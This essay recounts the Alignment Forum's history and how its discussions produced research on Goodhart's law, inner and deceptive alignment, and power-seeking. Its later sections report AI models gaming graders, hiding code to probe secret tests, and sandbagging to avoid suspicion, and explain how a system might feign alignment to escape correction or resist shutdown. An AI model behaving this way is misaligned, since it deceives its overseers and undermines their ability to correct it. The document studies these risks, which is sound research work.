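LessWrong displayed a main karma score that combined votes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a smaller one that counted only Alignment Forum votes. The Alignment Forum displayed only its own score. This partly answers the objection that karma measures what a community already thinks, because readers could see when researchers and the general readership disagreed about a post. But the two groups were not very independent, since nearly everyone working on alignment in 2018 had read the Sequences.

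Some LessWrong users resented the arrangement. One complained that the site now marked approved people with a special symbol, and asked the developers to "at least hide our lack of worth from us".

Posts were harder to get onto the Alignment Forum than comments. Habryka's announcement gave every member the power to promote posts, but for at least part of the period only eight moderators could do so, and other members could only suggest them. An author with a single post on the Forum asked why the moderators had chosen that one over three others that seemed more relevant. The author couldn't tell whether the moderators had read and rejected the others or had never looked at them. They had probably never looked, and one moderator admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly". In replies in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator described a period when nobody was paying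 attention to promotions or new members.

### What the first users wanted

The team surveyed the people it had invited to the test version, and 34 replied. It asked them how often they would want to see each kind of post if they saw one post a day. A score of 1 meant once a year, 2 every three or four months, 3 every month or two, 4 every week or two, and 5 a third of all posts.

| Kind of post | Mean score |
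|---|---|
| New theory, of the kind typical of MIRI or CHAI | 4.4 |
| New machine-learning work, typical of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams | 4.2 |
| Good informal discussion of methods and background assumptions | 4.1 |
| Clearer explanations or summaries of earlier research | 3.7 |
| Interesting formal work with a doubtful link to alignment | 3.5 |
| Good informal discussion of basic questions about advanced AI | 3.3 |
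| Forecasts of AI progress with no special bearing on alignment | 2.2 |
| New technical ideas unrelated to alignment | 2.2 |

The Alignment Forum's founders wanted posts on machine learning, which MIRI's old site had mostly excluded, almost as much as posts on theory. They also wanted informal argument about which research was worth doing and why, and few journals have much room for that.

The team also asked whether the link with LessWrong would make people contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference. The mean was 3.7 and the median 3, and only one person gave an answer below 3, meaning they would contribute less. These figures leave out any researchers who disliked LessWrong enough to ignore the invitation.

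Together, the 34 expected to write about one post and 3.2 comments a day. By August 2021 the forum had roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or about two posts and nine comments for each day since the launch, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), an updated guide to the site. We can't tell from these totals whether the original 34 did what they had predicted, because several hundred people had contributed by then and the totals may include older posts that the team imported. Posts averaged four or five comments, enough for a conversation but fewer than a popular post on the old LessWrong would have had.

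### What people published there

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to collect as much writing on the subject as they could. On 21 March 2022 they gathered all 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and compared them with 707 papers from arXiv, a site where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal. They found that output had grown from fewer than 20 items a year around 2017 to more than 400 by 2022.

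The forum itself probably accounts for some of this growth. It opened in 2018, and before then a researcher might have put a half-finished idea on a personal blog or in an email, which this count would miss. The posts imported from MIRI's old site fill only part of the gap.

Kirchner and colleagues sorted the material by subject, using a language model that turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. A program then divided the items into five groups, and the researchers chose a name for each based on its leading authors and most common words. Work on the foundations of alignment, human values and the governance of AI appeared mostly on the forum. Applied work, on agents that learn by trial and error and on tools such as language models, appeared mostly on arXiv. The choice of five groups was partly a matter of judgement. Many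 forum posts have no abstract, so the model used their opening paragraphs instead, and the groups may therefore reflect differences in writing style between the two sites as well as in subject. Still, the result fits what MIRI and the early users had wanted from a forum.

A few people wrote a large share of the theory. Most authors in the collection had fewer than five items, while six had more than 60. Of the 988 items in the foundations group, Stuart Armstrong at Oxford wrote 154, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both at MIRI, wrote 95 and 94. The five most prolific authors in that group wrote 444, or about 45 per cent, although this counts a jointly written post once for each author. In the group on language models and similar tools, the top five wrote only about 13 per cent.

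The comparison of 2,138 posts with 707 papers probably understates the number of papers. In the original count, arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and extended it by hand. They trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, papers increased as quickly as forum posts and outnumbered them by more than two to one.

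The program was fairly crude. Given one alignment paper and one AI paper that alignment researchers had merely cited, it rated the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so some of the 4,621 are probably ordinary AI research. The forum was clearly the main place for publishing alignment theory, but these figures can't show that it was the main place for alignment research as a whole.

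### What restricted membership gained and cost

Habryka argued that researchers would only use a closed forum. Almost everyone the team consulted before the launch said they would not take part in an open one, because the comments on open forums are usually so poor. On a closed forum, they could expect what they read to be worth their time and could share links with colleagues without embarrassment. Earlier online forums for alignment had mostly failed because too few people visited them. Many of the researchers the team most wanted were already checking LessWrong, so joining the two sites avoided that problem. This account is plausible, but it comes from the person who ran the forum, and nobody tried an open version for comparison.

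Peter Hase, a doctoral student working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, was among those who had trouble joining. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, Hase (2021) describes applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing. He and Owen Shen, a member, wrote a review of interpretability research that summarised 70 papers. Hase's third application also went unanswered. When Shen posted the review in April 2021, a software fault prevented Hase from replying to comments on it, even though the forum listed him as an author. Shen asked again for Hase to be admitted, and a moderator refused, then explained that nobody was in charge of admitting members.

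Hase was mostly worried about how the admission process would look to other academics. Concern about long-term AI risk was still a fringe view among AI researchers, and candidates for professorships avoided mentioning it in their job talks. He thought researchers would take the subject even less seriously if they heard that the only way into a safety forum was to post on a website about rationality and hope somebody noticed. He also thought that a membership based so heavily on trust could look like an old boys' club. He had some reason to think so, since the moderators did sometimes admit people because they knew their names or had met them at an event.

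Habryka replied that the forum was far more open than most of academia, because anyone could comment on LessWrong and get an answer, while commenting on a published journal paper is close to impossible. He compared membership to a place on a journal's editorial board, because members decided what others would see. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and forum member, partly agreed, but pointed out that academics would compare the forum with conferences, where anyone can submit a paper. Shah had not thought of writing a post on LessWrong as a way of submitting it to the Alignment Forum, and another regular user had not known that members promoted comments from LessWrong.

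Habryka apologised for the confusion. The moderators had judged that Hase did not yet meet their standard, but Habryka conceded that they might have a blind spot about interpretability. Interpretability work was easier to publish in ordinary computer science journals than MIRI's kind of theory, so much of it happened where the moderators were not looking. Although the forum had set out to bring different approaches together, its way of choosing members favoured the approaches its moderators knew best.

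The team had considered trial memberships but expected people to be angry when a trial ended in rejection. It also thought explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff. Even so, by August 2021 non-members could submit work directly to the forum. According to a later notice on the AI Alignment Forum, a submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and the moderators decide within three days whether to accept it to the forum too and give rejected authors an explanation of at least one sentence.

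The forum still had only 50 to 100 members, so most of the several hundred contributors must have got their work onto it without joining. The rules probably did more harm by discouraging people who gave up before they understood how the site worked than by keeping outsiders' work off the site, though nobody has counted the people who gave up.

### MIRI decides to keep its results private

On 22 November 2018, twenty-four days after the launch, MIRI, one of the forum's most important sources of research, announced that it would stop publishing most of its new results. Under the policy Soares described, MIRI would keep its discoveries internal unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected the release to make AI safer.

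He gave several reasons. MIRI was aiming for what he called deconfusion, or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared its current ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were full of good intuitions that few people could use until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. Explaining such ideas to outsiders took time that MIRI would rather spend on research.

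MIRI also feared that its ideas might help people build dangerous AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation, makes calculations safer but no faster, so publishing something like it would do no harm. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. A new idea about alignment might resemble either, and it could take years to find out which. Some MIRI researchers had begun to avoid promising lines of thought because they had not yet checked them for danger. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

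The Alignment Forum limited who could write so that researchers could talk without distraction. MIRI now extended that reasoning by limiting who could read its work. Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and to get criticism from researchers elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved their money. He still thought the research would go faster overall.

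The forum still received some of MIRI's work. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), sent four days later, lists several new public posts on alignment, and Garrabrant and Demski continued to publish. The private work was mainly a programme begun in 2017, which included a search for an alternative to modern machine learning methods that would be easier to understand and control. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that MIRI's senior staff had grown more pessimistic about the programme. Soares said it had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI was still publishing some theory, and it considered work by Garrabrant and by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel the most interesting of its public research that year.

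Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since most attempts to replace a field's foundations fail. But MIRI had given up criticism that might have exposed the problems sooner, and because the technical details stayed private, other researchers could learn very little from the failure.

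## How did forum posts turn into research papers?

Between 2017 and 2021, three ideas debated on the forums became research papers, and outsiders can still follow the public discussions, including the comments. Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law began as a blog post, and a co-author helped turn it into a paper within three months. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues wrote their account of inner alignment as a paper, then published it on the Alignment Forum in instalments. Alex Turner worked on a theorem about power for two years and revised it as forum readers found problems.

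### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. It matters for AI because engineers can rarely measure what they want. They train a system on a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with the goal, and a capable system may push the proxy much further than anyone has before.

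On 30 December 2017, Garrabrant published *Goodhart Taxonomy* on the test version of the new LessWrong. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, and illustrated all of them with height and basketball.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. An option with a very high score is probably good, but probably also lucky. Suppose that true quality and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. On average, half of any high score is then error, so an option that scores 4 is worth about 2. It is still a better choice than one that scores 3, which is worth about 1.5. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well as the best player, whose height Garrabrant lists as 6 feet 3 inches.

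Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

Extremal Goodhart happens when the proxy reaches values at which the usual pattern no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's geometric version, every possible option is a point in a disc, with the proxy increasing to the right and the goal increasing upward. Most points lie near a line that slopes up to the right, so a little optimisation, such as picking the rightmost of ten random points, usually gives a fairly high point as well. But the rightmost of an astronomical number of points will be at the disc's right edge, which is only halfway up, so that much optimisation gives up most of the gain in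 the goal.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy, as when aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. Garrabrant's AI example is a machine whose makers judge it by how it behaves in training, while it is too weak to take over. If its goal differs from theirs, it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to take over.

He suggested remedies for the first three, such as choosing an option with a high but not extreme score. For the adversarial type, he proposed a proxy so simple and pursued so hard that an adversary would have no room to interfere. He said this was not a good plan, but "it is just all I have".

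Readers mostly helped with the explanation. One found the post hard to follow, wrote a shorter version and collected the examples other people had suggested. The post now opens with a summary, probably because of this exchange. Others argued about whether the extremal type was a special case of the regressional one.

MIRI announced the fuller version in March 2018 (*New paper*, 2018), and Garrabrant credited David Manheim with helping to write it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave each type a simple mathematical model and divided three of them further. Extremal failures can come from a model that is too simple, such as a straight line that fits well only over a narrow range, or from a world that behaves differently beyond some point. Causal failures depend on where somebody intervenes. For example, a teacher who alters grades changes the measure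 without affecting learning. Adversarial failures now included cases where the incentive itself creates the problem, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

Some forum readers were still dissatisfied. One thought the regressional type was too general to be what Goodhart had meant, and the adversarial type too broad to be useful. The adversarial type was also the only one of the four defined by who was acting, while the others were defined by statistics or cause and effect. Manheim pointed out that the paper had already described it as less clear than the rest.

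This also became a practical problem. In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal type, but there are now many. One comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A training version of OpenAI's o3 model found a hidden grading script that checked for a particular pattern of code, so it added that pattern to a program that had no use for it. The study also cites tests by METR, another evaluator, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

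If a model like this has just picked up a bad habit, it is doing what the teacher did with the grades, and a better test should fix it. But if it is pursuing a high score as a goal, it is an adversary and will look for a flaw in the better test too. Engineers cannot use the taxonomy to tell which kind of model they have, because that depends on what the model is trying to do.

### Two sequences from the launch

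Garrabrant and Abram Demski returned to Goodhart's law in *Embedded Agency*, one of the Alignment Forum's three opening sequences. Most theory of rational choice treats an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, cannot be hurt by it and can consider every possible move. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and it is too small to hold a complete model of that world. It can alter itself, and a powerful search inside it might produce a component that pursues a different goal. Garrabrant and Demski explained these problems with hand-drawn cartoons and did not claim to have solved them. They turned the sequence into a paper in 2019.

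In his sequence *Value Learning*, Rohin Shah examined whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose, and the moves fit both explanations. Shah also doubted that an intelligent machine must pursue a goal in any meaningful sense. Any behaviour maximises some function, such as one that gives the highest score to exactly that behaviour, so the mathematics of rational choice cannot show by itself that a machine will scheme to get what it wants.

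### Inner alignment

Instead of writing a neural network's rules by hand, programmers choose an objective, a formula that scores the network's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what would happen if the trained network were itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Since the definition depends on what happens inside a system, it avoids Shah's problem that any behaviour maximises something.

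"Risks from Learned Optimization" called the training algorithm's target the base objective. It called a network that does its own optimising a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and called that network's goal the mesa-objective. Programmers do not choose the mesa-objective, because training keeps whichever goal happened to produce good scores. Getting this learned goal to match the base objective is the inner alignment problem. Getting the base objective to match what the programmers actually want is the outer alignment problem, which covers most of the community's older examples, such as the machine told to cure cancer. The paper added a way for a system to fail even when the programmers have written the right objective.

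Their simplest example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in training every door happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get the same score in every training maze, so the scores don't favor either. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first agent would head for the door and the second for the chair.

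| Where the agent ends up | Training objective: reach a door | Possible learned goal: reach something red |
|---|---|---|
| Red door, in training | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door, in the new maze | 1 | 0 |
| Red chair, in the new maze | 0 | 1 |

The agent's abilities carry over to the new maze but its goal does not, so it skilfully pursues the wrong goal and goes to the chair. This is worse than an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent would wander about and achieve nothing.

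Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons to expect trained systems to learn the wrong goals fairly often. One is that a proxy can be much easier to pursue than the intended goal. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans care about food, pain and company. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children twenty years later. They warned that this comparison with evolution would not stand up to close scrutiny. Another reason is that many wrong goals fit the training data, and some will probably be simpler than the right one.

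More varied training, with blue doors and red chairs, would correct the agent's mistake about colour. But it would also give a more capable system a better idea of what its trainers reward, which raises the paper's most alarming possibility, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned system has a goal that differs from the training objective, understands that training will change that goal if it scores badly, and scores well to preserve it.

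They illustrated this with an agent that starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It makes five runs, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on either of those, training replaces its goal with A. An agent that goes straight to B therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. Pretending to share the trainers' goal gets the agent to B more often whenever more than one run remains after training, and a commercial AI system may run millions of times.

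For this to happen, the system must have a goal that extends beyond the current run, know roughly what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues said it was unclear when training would produce such a far-reaching goal, and they distinguished whether these conditions could occur from whether they were likely.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also notes that deceptive alignment is a case of adversarial Goodhart. The training score is the proxy, good behaviour in use is the real goal, and the network is the adversary. Garrabrant was an author of both this paper and the earlier one on Goodhart's law, so the link may reflect how few people were involved more than how widely the idea had spread. Still, it is the kind of building on earlier work that Anna Salamon had hoped for when she argued for a single conversation.

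### What discussion added to the paper

The forum contributed mostly before publication. The Alignment Forum posts, collected as *Risks from Learned Optimization* (evhub, 2019) under Hubinger's username, serialize the paper, with one post for each section. But people around MIRI had already been talking about "optimization daemons", a term Hubinger and colleagues replaced because they thought it made the systems sound too human. They thanked thirteen people by name for comments on drafts, including Shah, Demski and Stuart Armstrong. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, supplied a distinction that deceptive alignment depends on, between a system that adopts the training objective as its own and one that merely learns what the objective is.

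Discussion after publication revealed weaknesses that had been missed at the draft stage. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research, Hubinger said that optimisation is notoriously hard to define and mentioned a recent Alignment Forum post by Alex Flint that tried to define it. If researchers cannot agree on what counts as an optimiser, they will disagree about whether a given network has a mesa-objective.

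Critics, eventually including Turner, later raised a more damaging objection to arguments that count how many bad goals would fit the training data. Such a count is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce a bad goal, because training does not choose at random among the functions that fit. For example, a network can learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though there are 100 million possible problems and practically every function that fits the examples gets most of the other problems wrong. The objection does not affect the maze example, which needs only one plausible wrong goal, but it removes much of the reason for expecting deception by default.

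### Testing for hidden goals

Small systems soon behaved like the red-door agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the case for catastrophe, thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems learn from more varied data. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer is some evidence that it understands what people mean, but answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of how a model would act.

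Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour instead. They were looking for reward-seeking, in which a model does what it expects the grader, the automated process that scores its work, to reward. As with the red doors, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its users look identical as long as the grader rewards what users want. To separate them, the researchers took two copies of the same model. They trained one on thousands of invented documents reporting, for instance, that the grader prefers a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they compared how often each copy used the style:

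gap = (rate when the grader likes it and users don't) − (rate when users like it and the grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party liked, not how AI models behaved, so that the model would have no example to copy.

The team needed the opposing preferences because a simpler version of the test had failed. In one case, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law and adopted the style. On short programming tasks, the method with opposing preferences correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

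They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their preferences among those three changed much less. In another test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish a task only by breaking that promise.

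| Version of o3 | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 per cent is not very surprising, because the late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents. The 9 per cent is more striking, because the model became honest when it had reason to think honesty would be rewarded. This suggests that good behaviour in a model like this might not last if the reward changed. But the public never used these versions, and the result holds only for the tasks in the study.

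The findings support the central claim of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, that a high score does not show what a model is aiming at. They fit the paper's vocabulary less well, because a model that aims for the grader's approval is pursuing something very close to the training objective, and one could call that a failure of outer alignment. The model's behavior departs from the intended goal when the grader is mistaken or absent.

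The experiment also does not show deceptive alignment, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately counted a model as reward-seeking whether it sought the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal. Only the second would be the deception that Hubinger's team described.

The evidence is better for one of the conditions they set, that a model knows training is selecting for something. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In another case, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That is plainly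 deception, but hiding a cheat once is much less than protecting a lasting goal from its trainers.

### Turner's theorem about power

The argument that machines with almost any goal would seek resources and resist shutdown had rested on thought experiments such as the computer calculating pi. Turner, then at Oregon State University, tried to prove a version of it. He explained the idea on the forums in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019). The paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), first came out that December, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the final version in 2021.

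A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simple mathematical model of a world. It has a list of states, actions that move an agent from one state to another, and a reward for each state. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action. In Turner's example, the agent can eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can then eat chocolate or hug a friend. Candy, chocolate and the hug are all final states, so the agent stays in whichever it chooses and collects that state's reward forever.

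Suppose we don't know the agent's reward function, so we give each state a random reward between 0 and 1. A patient agent's choice depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting. Waiting is therefore the right choice for two-thirds of the possible reward functions, even though none of them specifically rewards keeping options open.

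Turner defined an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there on average, over all these possible rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. The best of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). A patient agent therefore has a power of 3/4 at the start, 2/3 after waiting and 1/2 after taking the candy.

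The final paper no longer needs the random rewards. Take any three different rewards and assign them to candy, chocolate and the hug in every possible order. There are six orders. Candy gets the highest reward in two of them, and waiting is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this. Suppose that actions a and b lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and that a's set contains a copy of b's, meaning that it would match if we swapped the labels on some pairs of states. Suppose also that no other useful outcome shares any states with these sets. Then for every reward function, counting all the ways to reassign its rewards among the states:

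(number that favour a over b) ≥ (number that favour b over a)

Shutdown is a single final state, while an agent that stays on can usually reach many others. If a world has 1,000 possible final states and random rewards, shutdown is the best one for only one reward function in 1,000. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where dying leads to one "game over" screen and surviving leaves thousands of outcomes open. Under most reward functions, staying alive is therefore better, although very few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

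The theorem assumes that the agent can see all of a finite world and always makes the best possible choice. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but did not prove it. They also noted that the count gives equal weight to every reassignment of rewards, while designers try to choose good ones. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee in one small example from at least half of the reassignments to at least three-quarters, and extended the theory to agents that do not choose perfectly.

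### How readers changed it

The forum discussion of this paper was longer and more technical than a typical journal review. Turner completely rewrote the original post for LessWrong's review of 2019. In mid-2021, a reader who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper complained that it was hard to tell which worlds the theorem covered. An early draft had stated that far-sighted agents would usually acquire resources, and the reader noted that this had since become a conjecture.

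They then argued at length over the draft's claim that a robot crossing a room would tend to avoid breaking a vase, since breaking it reduces the robot's options. The reader answered that for every reward function that gives more reward for an intact vase, there is a mirror image that gives more for a broken one, and many others give the same reward either way. Turner replied that he had meant only that the robot would tend not to break the vase immediately, because it could always break it later. The published sentence now includes the word "immediately".

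The reader also showed that the theorem can fail in a version of Pac-Man where a ghost moves at random, because the player can no longer be sure of reaching any particular final state. The published paper includes the caveat that irregular randomness can make the theorem's conditions hard to meet, and explains more clearly how to apply them when an agent faces an irreversible choice. The reader and Turner never agreed on how much the theorem mattered. The reader thought nobody should cite it as proof of a core argument for AI risk. Turner agreed, but thought the paper already had enough caveats.

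### Does the theorem apply to real machines?

Thorstad argues that the theorem falls well short of what the case for catastrophe requires. Even if power is useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it, or may not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

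He also offers a counterexample that replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states he calls Dreamland, where the machine can move about freely counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could make machines safe simply by building a Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible machine would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then counting states is also a poor way to predict how it would treat shutdown.

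A defender might answer that the model should include only differences that matter to a plausible goal, and that few plausible goals distinguish one way of counting sheep from another. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on a judgement, not covered by the theorem, about which goals are plausible. A forum reader had made a related point years earlier by showing that you can redraw any of these worlds so that every state gives the agent equal power, by adding a record of past actions to each state. Turner accepted this and replied that the argument about power doesn't apply to a world drawn that way.

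Turner himself went further in May 2023, when he added a note to the top of his post calling it "beautiful", correct in its narrow claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. In modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the network, and the finished network won't necessarily have reward as its goal or act to maximise it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had drawn a similar distinction in 2019 between the objective used in training and the goal a network learns. Turner now lists the thousands of hours he spent on such theorems among his public mistakes.

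Turner later wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to produce one that deliberately seeks reward. The o3 results make that hard to maintain, since later versions increasingly did what they expected the grader to reward, and sometimes said so in their reasoning. But these results do little to support the theorem. A model that follows its grader would accept being shut down if it expected the grader to reward that, and counting all possible reward functions doesn't show which ones a company actually uses.

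## How did the forums' view of when and how AI becomes dangerous change?

In 2016, the usual story was that one machine would improve itself over days or weeks and take control of a world that otherwise looked much like today's. By the end of 2021, forum readers also had a rival story, in which people gradually lose control to many AI systems doing ordinary work, and a forecast that included a date, which MIRI had declined to give. Yudkowsky rejected much of both the rival story and the forecast.

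### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky thought many AI researchers were waiting for a signal that would never come. They believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities, was still too far off for anyone to do useful safety work on it. He answered them in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

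The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people check whether others look worried, and see everyone else trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people out of the building because nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs, but none short of a working AGI that everyone would accept as a reason to act.

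He didn't expect experts to provide one either, because not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one.

Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts miss a breakthrough. His evidence about AI researchers is better. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. They had just agreed that AGI was very far off, but at first no one answered. Then one suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another suggested scoring 80 or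 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, scores on that test unexpectedly jumped, though not as far as 80 per cent.

He also cited a survey of 352 researchers. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. A random subset was asked about every task instead, and its answer was 44 years. This small change in wording moved the answer by 77 years, so most respondents probably hadn't worked out a forecast.

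His prediction that no sign will convince everyone is hard to get wrong, since a few prominent doubters are enough to make it true. But his advice doesn't depend on it. He suggested that anyone planning to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they could think of, then publish it, however bad it was.

### Takeoff over years

Paul Christiano agreed that AI could be catastrophic but expected more warning. He argued for this in *Takeoff speeds*, published on his blog on 24 February 2018, and in a shorter forum post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

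Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far quicker than ordinary economic growth. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, and doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, notes that Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff is moderate by that standard. One reader complained that the name suggested a world where human-level robots had been running around for decades.

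Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly less powerful AI first, and it would already transform the economy and warfare. He thought nuclear weapons were the best counterexample, but in that case there is a large physical gap between the energy in chemical explosives and the energy in atomic nuclei.

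People who expected a fast takeoff often pointed to chimpanzees. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build cities. They suggested that intelligence might depend on some missing ingredient, and that an AI that acquired it would leap ahead. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. When it began to favour that ability in our ancestors, progress was quick because many easy improvements remained. He argued that AI companies try to make their systems useful throughout development, so they should leave fewer easy improvements unmade. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

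In the forum discussion, a reader asked about John von Neumann, who was far better at mathematics than other people even though his brain was about the same size. Christiano compared differences in intelligence to differences in running speed, then looked up how long each successive 50 per cent increase in the land speed record had taken. The increases were closer together than he expected, and he posted them even though they seemed to undermine his point. Some readers said the chimpanzee section had changed their minds. Another became more doubtful of gradual takeoff, because he had expected a better case from someone who had thought about it so much.

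Christiano didn't think a slow takeoff would be safe. It might last only a few years, and he imagined people trying to control AGI in a world "where everything is already going crazy". A commenter argued that it could be more dangerous than a fast one, because a safe AI would have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier.

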